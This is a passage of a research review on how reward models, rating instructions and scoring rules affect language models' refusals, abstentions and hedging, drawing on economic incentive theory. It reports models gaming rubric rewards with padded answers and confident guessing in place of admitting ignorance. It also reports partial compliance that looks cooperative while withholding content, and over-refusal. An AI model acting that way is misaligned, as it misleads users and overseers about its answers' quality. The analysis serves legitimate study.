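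When all the relevant terms in Zheng and colleagues' regression are added, participants with malicious motives were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal than participants with benign motives were. The two groups were almost equally satisfied with partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but the combined terms reverse that conclusion for most kinds of refusal. They base it on negative interaction terms, which can't be read alone because the regression has a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive.

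These ratings provide little evidence about refusals of truly dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues checked that none of the replies contained harmful content, even those that fully complied with a malicious participant. A chatbot also usually doesn't know a user's motive, so refusing to explain how to check someone's academic record would normally be an over-refusal.

### How reward models rank the same strategies

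Zheng and colleagues then scored the five strategies with five public reward models, all from 2024, and with GPT-4o as a judge. They used 45 harmless-sounding requests of their own and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. They presented each request in three versions, with no motive, a benign motive or a malicious motive.

These reward models did not consistently penalise refusals. For the harmless-sounding requests, most scored full and partial compliance highest when the motive was benign, but favoured direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. Malicious users seldom state their motives, however, so these scores may be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

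The reward models' rankings differed more on the CASE-Bench requests. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a Tülu 2.5 model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Two developers training the same policy on the same prompts could therefore move its refusal rate in opposite directions by choosing different reward models.

The reward models conflicted most clearly with the human ratings on partial compliance. Participants preferred it to every other kind of refusal, but the models often ranked it last among the four. Several models ranked direct refusal, which participants liked least, above everything else when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, and suggest this helps explain why the nine chatbots they tested rarely used it.

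The reward models may be right to score partial compliance low. Partial compliance works by appearing to cooperate. Participants judged it only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a direct refusal, so some of them may not have realised how much was missing. They also rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons. A developer who wants a chatbot to be open about what it withholds has good reason to penalise partial compliance, however much users like it.

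### Abstaining when the documents hold no answer

Some chatbots answer questions from a set of retrieved documents, such as statutes or court guidance. If the documents don't contain the answer, the chatbot should abstain by saying so. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models give credit for this. It drew on ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark of paired responses. In some of the pairs, one response answers and the other abstains. The answer should score higher when the documents contain the information needed, and the abstention should score higher when they don't.

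The ordinary language models tested usually scored the answer higher, whether the pair called for an answer or an abstention. They were right in 74% to 93% of the pairs that called for an answer but in only 20% to 36% of those that called for an abstention. If a model ignored the documents and favoured answers equally often in both kinds of pair, its two percentages would add up to about 100. These models' totals ranged from 102 to 125, so the documents had only a modest effect on which response scored higher.

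Most of these models had no training as judges. Franzone and colleagues scored each response by the total log-probability that the model assigned to its words, which tends to favour short responses whatever their merit. Skywork-Reward-8B, a learned reward model that produces its own score, avoids that problem but did even worse, scoring a warranted abstention above an unsupported answer in only 2% of pairs (apparently one pair out of 50). SFR-Judge-8B, trained specifically to judge responses, got 50% of these pairs right. One poor result on a small sample can't establish how reward models in general score abstentions, but it shows that a widely used one can score unsupported answers higher almost every time.

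Fine-tuning helped considerably. Franzone and colleagues trained the language model Ministral-8B on pairs from ContextualJudgeBench and their own legal dataset. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The model's score rose from 30% to 78% on pairs that called for an abstention and from 74% to 93% on pairs that called for an answer. It had therefore learned something about when to abstain, because simply favouring abstentions would have made it worse on the second kind of pair.

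The rejected responses were important to this result. When the researchers trained Ministral-8B only to imitate the preferred responses, its overall accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench rose by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for DPO. Imitation makes a good abstention more probable, but it doesn't directly train the model to make the unsupported answer less probable.

Response length was a confound in their legal dataset, which they built from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. When the documents did not contain the answer, the preferred abstentions averaged 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected answers averaged 104. When the documents did contain it, the preferred answers averaged 94 tokens and the rejected abstentions 11. Favouring the longer response was therefore right only when the documents contained the answer. Training on these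 pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on the legal benchmark from 59% to only 62%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, training raised it to 82%. Some of that gain may come from similar rewriting of the test pairs, but it suggests that a preference about length can easily be mistaken for a preference about refusal.

Franzone and colleagues did not use the improved judges to train a chatbot, so it remains unknown how much more often one would abstain.

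### Equal refusal rates in a preference dataset

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. They found refusals in 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and concluded that refusal alone has little influence on preference. This seems to contradict the idea that raters dislike refusals.

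A rate above 70% is hard to believe. Oprea and Bâra don't say what their detector counts as a refusal, and none of their six sample final responses is a flat refusal. One begins "No, sorry!" before defending its list of pen pranks, and another says it can't do exactly what the user wants, then suggests a different prank. A detector that searched for apologetic phrases might count both as refusals, but such phrases are an unreliable guide. For the hand-labelled sample, Pasch selected pairs in which at least one reply contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and only 35% of the replies in those pairs were refusals.

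The two rates may also be close because the detector was run on whole conversations instead of only the last replies. The samples show whole conversations, and the average lengths that Oprea and Bâra give for chosen and rejected responses, 956 and 940 characters, suggest that they measured whole conversations too. The two versions of a conversation in HH-RLHF are often identical until the last reply, so an apology in an earlier turn would be counted in both. This would make the rates almost equal, whatever raters thought of refusals.

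Equal refusal rates among chosen and rejected responses, even if measured accurately, would not show that raters were indifferent. For example, in 1,000 pairs that each contain one refusal and one answer, half the requests might be dangerous, and raters might choose the refusal for 400 of the 500 dangerous requests and 100 of the 500 harmless ones. Refusals would then make up half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, even though raters chose refusals for 80% of the dangerous requests and answers for 80% of the harmless ones. This matters particularly for HH-RLHF because it combines conversations collected for helpfulness with others collected for harmlessness.

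Oprea and Bâra also gave reward models the refusal indicator as an extra input. The indicator raised the accuracy of their best model from 72% to 74%, while a toxicity score raised it to 78%. The small gain is consistent with refusal having little influence, but the model's input already included the text of each refusal, so the indicator added little information.

### When the rating instructions set the score

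Arena voters decide for themselves what makes a reply better. Developers who collect preference data can instead tell raters how to treat refusals, and those instructions can determine whether a refusal scores above or below the alternatives.

Franzone and colleagues wrote such a rule for their legal dataset. An abstention ranks above any attempted answer when the documents lack the evidence, and below any attempt when they contain it. The rule is balanced, but 610 of the resulting pairs favour an answer over an abstention and only 347 favour the abstention. A reward model that couldn't tell the two situations apart would therefore learn to score abstentions lower. The same can happen when developers pool preferences from harmless and harmful prompts.

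A rating scale can also place bare refusals above harmful answers but below responses that warn and advise the user. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of responses to prompts that include images, and rated helpfulness and safety separately. On their safety scale, which runs from −3 to +3, harmful responses receive negative scores, basic refusals without guidance receive 0 or 1, and responses with stronger warnings and advice receive 2 or 3. Ji and colleagues reason that a warning with a detailed explanation is safer than a bare refusal.

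Whether a refusal scores low thus depends on what the judge is supposed to reward and on which other responses the policy produces for that request. Suppose a policy responds to a dangerous request with a bare refusal 50% of the time (reward 0), a refusal with advice 30% of the time (reward 2) and a harmful answer 20% of the time (reward −2). At β = 1, the exponential formula changes these shares to 18%, 81% and 1%. Bare refusals become much rarer, but the policy now declines 99% of these requests instead of 80%. Someone who counted only replies such as "I can't help with that" could mistake the sharp fall in bare refusals for a loss of safety.

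## Does incentive theory predict that unmeasured behaviours will be neglected?

A safe behaviour can also become rarer when the reward doesn't depend on it. If raters judge only whether a coding assistant finished the job, the assistant earns the same reward whether or not it asked before deleting files. According to the exponential formula, asking should stay as common as it was in the reference policy, but economists who study pay would expect it to become rarer, because a worker rewarded for one task has less time for the others.

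### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that appear in tests and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

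In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. The two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes extra effort on the other more costly, as when both use the same hours. They are complements if work on one makes the other easier. The best bonus for test scores equals the following quantity, scaled down if scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk:

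B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The fraction, which depends on the teacher's costs, is the amount of higher-order teaching lost for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit and each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 0.5. The best bonus is 1 if the tasks don't affect each other, and above 1 if they are complements, because the fraction is then negative. A bonus for measured work therefore causes neglect of unmeasured work when the tasks compete, but it can help unmeasured work when they are complements.

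When tasks compete strongly for a worker's attention, the best bonus can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention away from detail, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. The fixed fee works only because they assume that people will do some work without extra pay and will divide that work as the employer prefers.

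An employer can weaken the bonus, restrict the competing activities, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Strengthening the KL penalty in RLHF resembles weakening the bonus, because it reduces the reward's influence on what the model does.

### Attributes left out of an objective

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied a related part of economics to AI. It argues that reward functions, like contracts, can't cover every circumstance, so researchers should design for a permanent gap between what a system optimises and what people want.

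Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled what happens when a system's objective omits some of the attributes people value. Resources in the model are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

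Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, its total is 16, so this optimisation makes it worse. A feed that starts with a total below 14.1 would gain.

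A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. One is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do unlimited damage. This doesn't fit a behaviour's frequency very well, because a model can't hedge less than 0% of the time. The first theorem is more relevant, and it implies that the model would stop hedging altogether if hedges used resources and the reward ignored them.

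Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can avoid this loss by holding the omitted attributes at their starting levels. People can also revise the objective as conditions change, so that it always includes the attributes they currently care about most. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can respond.

### Wang and Huang's effective weights

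In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training. They claim to prove that any optimised AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whichever training method its developers use.

Their proof starts from four axioms. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are. The system's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation. Finally, effort is limited. Few researchers would dispute these, but the result also needs a more specific assumption, which is that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

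- measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the dimension's true importance to the designer and r is its weight in the reward. The system has partly absorbed the designer's goals, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives its behaviour instead of those goals. At λ = 1 an unmeasured dimension has no weight, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

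Wang and Huang also assume that effort improves each quality with diminishing returns. In Proposition 1, they state that the system puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than it would under the best possible use of the same total effort, and that the total value of the output is lower.

The proof uses the ratio of a dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index, D. For an unmeasured dimension, D is 1 − λ. For a measured one, it is λr/w + 1 − λ, which is higher if r is positive. If an unmeasured dimension received at least its ideal amount of effort, every other dimension would too, because none has a lower D, and the measured ones would receive more than their ideal amounts. The total would then exceed the budget, so an unmeasured dimension must receive less than its ideal amount.

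Suppose quality equals the square root of effort, so that each dimension receives effort in proportion to the square of its effective weight. There are three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1. λ is 0.8, and the two measured dimensions have reward weights of 2 and 1.2. Because the true weights are 1, each dimension's effective weight equals its D.

| Dimension | Reward weight r | Effective weight and D | Square | Share of effort | Ideal share |
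|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (measured) | 2 | 1.80 | 3.24 | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| Second (measured) | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| Third (unmeasured) | – | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.9% | 33.3% |

The third quality falls to 16% of its ideal level, and the total value of the output falls by 15%.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on λ. The unmeasured dimension would receive 6.7% of the effort with λ = 0.5 and 20% with λ = 0.2. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, but they don't do this for any actual system. Their result therefore predicts that the unmeasured dimension will receive too little effort, but not whether the shortfall is large enough to matter.

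Proposition 1 also does not show whether training makes a behaviour rarer than it was before. It compares the trained system with the system at λ = 0, which in the model already does exactly what the designer wants. No reference policy does that, so the proposition can hold even when training has made the behaviour more common.

### A mistaken threshold

Wang and Huang state in part (b) of a corollary that, when effort is equally productive in every dimension, a measured dimension receives too much effort exactly when its reward weight r exceeds its true weight w, or equivalently when D exceeds 1. The second dimension in the example contradicts this. Its reward weight is 1.2, its true weight is 1 and its D is 1.16, yet it receives 29.1% of the effort instead of a third. This is because the total effort is fixed and the first dimension's weight is even more inflated.

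To find the correct threshold, consider the value of one more unit of effort. At any optimum this value is the same in every dimension, since otherwise it would pay to move effort. Economists call it the budget multiplier. Let μ* be the multiplier for the system's allocation, which uses effective weights, and μ_ideal the multiplier for the ideal allocation, which uses true weights. In each dimension,

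effective weight × marginal product under the system's allocation = μ*

true weight × marginal product under the ideal allocation = μ_ideal

where the marginal product is the quality gained from a little more effort. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

(marginal product under the system's allocation) / (marginal product under the ideal allocation) = (μ* / μ_ideal) / D

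With diminishing returns, a dimension's marginal product falls as it receives more effort, so it receives too much effort exactly when D exceeds μ* / μ_ideal. In the example, with a total budget of 1, μ* is 1.075 and μ_ideal is 0.866, which gives a threshold of 1.24. The second dimension's D of 1.16 is below that threshold. Its reward weight would have to exceed about 1.35 for it to receive more than a third of the effort.

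The corollary can also fail in the other direction. If both measured dimensions have a reward weight of 0.5, then each has a D of 0.6, and part (c) implies that they will receive too little effort. In fact, each receives 47% of the effort because the unmeasured dimension has an even lower D of 0.2.

A threshold of 1 can't be right in general, because the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Reward weights of 8 and 4.8 with λ = 0.5 produce the same division of effort as in the table, but raise the second dimension's D from 1.16 to 2.9.

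Proposition 1 still holds after this correction, since the ratio of the multipliers always lies between the lowest and highest values of D. Wang and Huang's explanation of sycophancy also holds. They consider only two dimensions, factual accuracy and user satisfaction, and suppose that raters overweight satisfaction relative to accuracy. With two dimensions, the one with the higher D always receives too much effort. Developers could still use D to compare dimensions, but they can't conclude from a value above 1 that a dimension won't be neglected.

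### A penalty can be worse than no measurement

Wang and Huang assume that every measured dimension has a positive reward weight. Hedging may not meet this condition, given that Fein and colleagues found reward models scoring hedged answers below plain ones even when the answers were wrong. If a warranted hedge has a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of −0.2, then with λ = 0.8 its D is

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.04

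An unmeasured behaviour would have a D of 0.2. Once the reward weight falls below −0.25, the penalised behaviour's D becomes negative, and the system would avoid that behaviour even if it took no effort.

Proposition 1 can also fail when a dimension is penalised. If a system has only two dimensions of equal true importance, one with a reward weight of −0.2 and one unmeasured, it puts 96% of its effort into the unmeasured dimension, which should receive half.

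This changes what developers should do. Wang and Huang recommend extending evaluation to more of the high-risk dimensions. That would help a previously unmeasured behaviour if the new measurement favoured it. But if the same raters who dislike hedges scored them explicitly, hedging could go from unmeasured to penalised.

### One score can depend on many qualities

For AI systems that use tools, Wang and Huang predict that the problem grows with the number of tools. They assume (Axiom 5) that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools each add another. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covered five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. As the number of tools grows, the covered share approaches zero unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square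 of that number.

Wang and Huang argue that a reward model with a single output measures only one dimension, however complex it is inside, and leaves the rest uncontrolled. This is their reply to the objection that a reward model could score the whole sequence of actions at once.

This reply is mistaken because a single output can depend on several qualities. In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's true objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. In the square-root example, a system rewarded with the plain sum of the three qualities would devote exactly a third of its effort to each. One number is enough to determine the whole allocation because returns diminish and the budget is limited. Wang and Huang also propose finding a reward weight for each quality by differentiating the reward model's score, which makes sense only if that score can depend on several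 qualities.

A single score can still hide problems. A long, well-organised report may earn enough to make up for an assistant's failure to ask before it deleted something, and a judge who reads a record of hundreds of actions may not notice that failure. But to predict neglect, researchers have to measure how much the score changes depending on whether the assistant asks, because they can't infer neglect just from the reward model producing one number.

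### Declining may cost no effort

The idea of a limited effort budget applies to some safe behaviours better than others. A coding assistant has to run the tests to report that two of them fail, and a legal chatbot has to read its documents to tell that they don't contain the answer. If the reward doesn't measure this checking and is higher for long, polished responses, a model may well check less.

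Abstaining takes very little effort, because a response such as "I don't know" is usually much shorter than an answer. If answering and abstaining earned the same reward, limited effort would therefore favour abstaining.

Refusals also don't fit the idea that a model divides its effort among several qualities. A model can put 70% of its effort into accuracy and 30% into clarity, but it usually has to either meet a request or decline it. The exponential formula describes that choice more directly because it compares the scores of complete responses.

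The work that leads to a good abstention can also improve measured qualities. A chatbot that reads its documents carefully will give more accurate answers and notice more often that no answer is available. Accuracy and noticing missing answers are complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, so rewarding accuracy could make a model better at recognising when to abstain. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured qualities can benefit from related measured ones, but hold that some shortfall remains unless the two are perfectly correlated. Training could still make a model better at recognising unanswerable questions but less likely to admit it has no answer, since recognising and admitting depend on different incentives.

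### Turning D into a measure of coverage

Wang and Huang argue that developers could compute D before deploying a system, taking the reward weights from the reward model and the true weights from experts or user studies. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining how reward models work internally, includes a distortion index based on this proposal, but the index measures something rather different from D.

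The user names the quality dimensions of interest and supplies probes, which are pairs of responses labelled with the dimensions they test. For each probe, the library finds the difference between the two responses' scores. It then rescales these differences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If a dimension's probes have rescaled values c₁, c₂ and so on, its effective coverage is

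1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

Two probes with values of 0.5 give a coverage of 0.75. Coverage here means how well the probes register a quality, not how many questions a model answers. The library then computes

D = 1 − coverage / highest coverage of any dimension

If the best-covered dimension has a coverage of 0.9, a dimension with a coverage of 0.75 has a D of 0.17. A high D means a dimension is at risk of neglect, whereas in Wang and Huang's version a low value does.

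Nadaf's index includes neither λ nor the true weights, and it depends partly on which probes the user chooses. A dimension with no probes gets the maximum D of 1, even if the reward model responds to it strongly. Adding probes can lower D without any change to the reward model. The rescaling also blurs the difference between ignoring a behaviour and penalising it. For example, score differences of 3 for accuracy, 0 for asking before acting and −2 for a warranted hedge would become 1, 0.4 and 0. Asking before acting then appears partly covered although it has no effect on the score, while the penalised hedge appears merely uncovered.

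Finding the true reward weights may be difficult even with access to a reward model's internals. Nadaf ranked the components of two reward models by their direct contribution to the score, and again by how much the score changed when a component's activity was swapped between a better and a worse response. The two rankings did not agree, with an average correlation of −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, although each average came from only three preference pairs.

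Nadaf also added directions associated with hedging and with confidence to the activations of the reward model Skywork. The hedging direction raised its score by 0.71 points per unit, and the confidence direction raised it by 0.77. Since hedging and confidence are near opposites, the directions probably also captured something else that the two sets of examples shared. A developer who read 0.71 as the reward weight for hedging could conclude that the reward model favours hedges, when comparing complete answers might show the opposite.

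Nadaf proposes a direct test of the theory. Researchers would leave one quality out of a reward model's training, use the index to predict which quality would decline, then train a policy with PPO and check the prediction. Nadaf has not run this experiment, and Wang and Huang also leave empirical tests to future work.

### Evidence from rubric-based training

The closest evidence comes from experiments that use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually their weighted sum. A rubric makes it fairly clear what the reward measures, so researchers can check whether other qualities decline, though they still have to establish why. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities as one of several forms of reward hacking and warns against combining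 these forms into a single rate.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions with rubric rewards. Its score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

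This looks like the neglect that Wang and Huang predict. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. But both usually preferred the trained model in dialogue and almost always preferred it in writing, and they disagreed about science.

Omission from the rubric seems to explain only part of the medical results. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, since no criterion forbade this. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. The rubric did include critical recommendations, but a model could easily make up the lost points with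 content that took less effort to produce.

The researchers then grouped the criteria without changing any of them, and gave a response credit for a group only if it met all the criteria in it. This recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Since the criteria were the same, greater coverage can't explain the improvement. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and Huang's argument that a single holistic score loses the most information.

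Weakening the incentive worked less well than Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory might suggest. A stronger KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only once it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The researchers' preferred method combined grouping with an explicit failure condition for each group, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

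Errors by the judge can also make reward diverge from quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these errors from gaps in the rubric by checking the training judge's decisions against three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

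Better judging did not close the whole gap. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content and left important failures unspecified, though they describe their evidence as correlational. They didn't add the missing criteria and retrain to test whether the omissions caused the decline.

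*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step improved scores on outside tests and reduced overclaiming. Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked well in most settings. This doesn't contradict incentive theory, even though each update measured fewer qualities, because no criterion was permanently unmeasured and each kept roughly its original relative weight over many updates. The paper's explanation is that a changing rubric makes stable shortcuts harder to exploit. If that is right, a model can learn to overclaim less without a new criterion that rewards caution.

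## What does a fixed score for abstaining do to how often a model abstains?

With a fixed weighting scheme, anyone can work out in advance when abstaining pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer costs λ. A model with probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × λ

by answering. This exceeds a only when

p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, which depends only on where the abstention score lies between the scores for a wrong and a right answer. Scoring +1 for correct, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for wrong therefore gives the same threshold, 0.5, as scoring +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong.

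The table below covers questions that a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. Its last two columns apply the exponential formula to a model that abstained on 20% of these questions before training. They assume that the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so only the average score for answering matters.

| Scheme (right / abstain / wrong) | Threshold | Average score for answering | Abstentions at β = 1 | at β = 0.05 |
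|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 16% | 0.06% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 27% | 99.9% |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 60% | nearly 100% |

The first scheme is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. Under the other two, abstaining scores better when the model has a 30% chance of being right, but the two schemes differ on easier questions. At a 60% chance, answering averages 0.2 points under the second scheme and -0.6 under the third.

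Training can produce too few abstentions even without a learned reward model, as long as an abstention scores no better than an error. The first row is an example, since it involves no rater who dislikes "I don't know".

The threshold applies to the model's estimate of its chance of success. A model that is right half the time but behaves as if it were right 90% of the time will keep answering even with a penalty of 3, so a well-chosen score can still produce too few abstentions.

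### Exams that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading is a major reason why language models state falsehoods confidently. They start with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to answer at least 20% of birthday questions wrongly.

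Later training could replace these guesses with abstentions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They prove that when every response scores either 0 or 1, and abstentions always score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1 and so has an expected score above 0. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains.

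"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential evaluations in mid-2025. They came from two general leaderboards, plus the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark responses from 1 to 10. Its guidelines assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below an answer that contains fabrications.

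Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives, which they did not test by training models. Developers don't have to train on the scores that leaderboards report, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems often uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward. The argument applies directly in those cases.

The proof shows that guessing scores better than abstaining, but not by how much. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under right-or-wrong grading it scores on average less than 0.003 points more than abstaining. Even at β = 0.05, that would reduce a 20% abstention rate only to about 19%. The incentive to guess is much stronger on questions that the model often gets right. If training also makes models stop abstaining on questions they have almost no chance of getting right, the most likely explanation is that they are carrying over a habit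 learned on answerable questions.

### Training on problems that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found evidence of this carry-over. They used PPO to train four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

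All four models abstained less after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. That is a relative drop of 73%, while the paper's abstract says such training could reduce abstentions by more than 80%. A model should abstain on all of these problems, so even 30% was far too low.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition, making one vague, or adding a contradiction. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 1 and any answer earned 0. Each cell below compares ordinary training with training on the mixed problems.

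| Model | Abstentions, unanswerable word problems | Abstentions, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, 2023 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

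For the three larger models, a modest change in the training problems raised abstention far above its level before the drop. The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems in training before it abstained reliably. Raising the share to 50% reduced accuracy, with Qwen2.5-7B's average over the answerable sets falling from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the factual questions that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their evaluation can't establish this, because every answerable question in it was mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would also score close to 100% on the unanswerable factual questions.

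Their reward also teaches something narrower than admitting ignorance. If a problem has an answer but is too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns nothing. Suppose that a problem has probability s of being unanswerable, and that the model would solve it with probability q if it were answerable. Abstaining earns s on average and answering earns (1 − s) × q, so abstaining pays only when

s > q / (1 + q)

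If q is 0.3, the model should abstain when the problem is at least 23% likely to be unanswerable. If q is 0.9, the threshold is 47%. Abstaining is therefore somewhat more attractive on hard problems, but only because the problem might be unanswerable, so a model that is sure a problem has an answer should always guess.

### The price of a needless abstention

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used the same unanswerable problems but also penalized the model for abstaining on answerable ones. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked examples, some of which showed how to abstain and explain what was missing. They then applied reinforcement learning on a mix of problems, roughly 30% of them unanswerable. On the unanswerable problems, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation correctly identified what was missing.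 On answerable problems, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention lost 0, 0.5 or 1 point.

If c is the charge and v is the average reward for abstaining on an unanswerable problem, the condition for abstaining becomes

s > (q + c) / (q + c + v)

For a model with a 60% chance of solving an answerable problem and a 50% chance of explaining a gap correctly, v is 0.65. With no penalty, it should abstain when the problem is more than 48% likely to be unanswerable. This threshold rises to 63% with a half-point penalty and 71% with a one-point penalty. Results on a test set of about 2,900 questions only partly follow this pattern.

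| Training | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No charge | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Charge of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Charge of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Introducing a penalty for abstaining reduced abstentions on both answerable and unanswerable questions, as expected. Doubling the penalty should have reduced them further, but abstentions on unanswerable questions rose by four points. This may just be variation between training runs.

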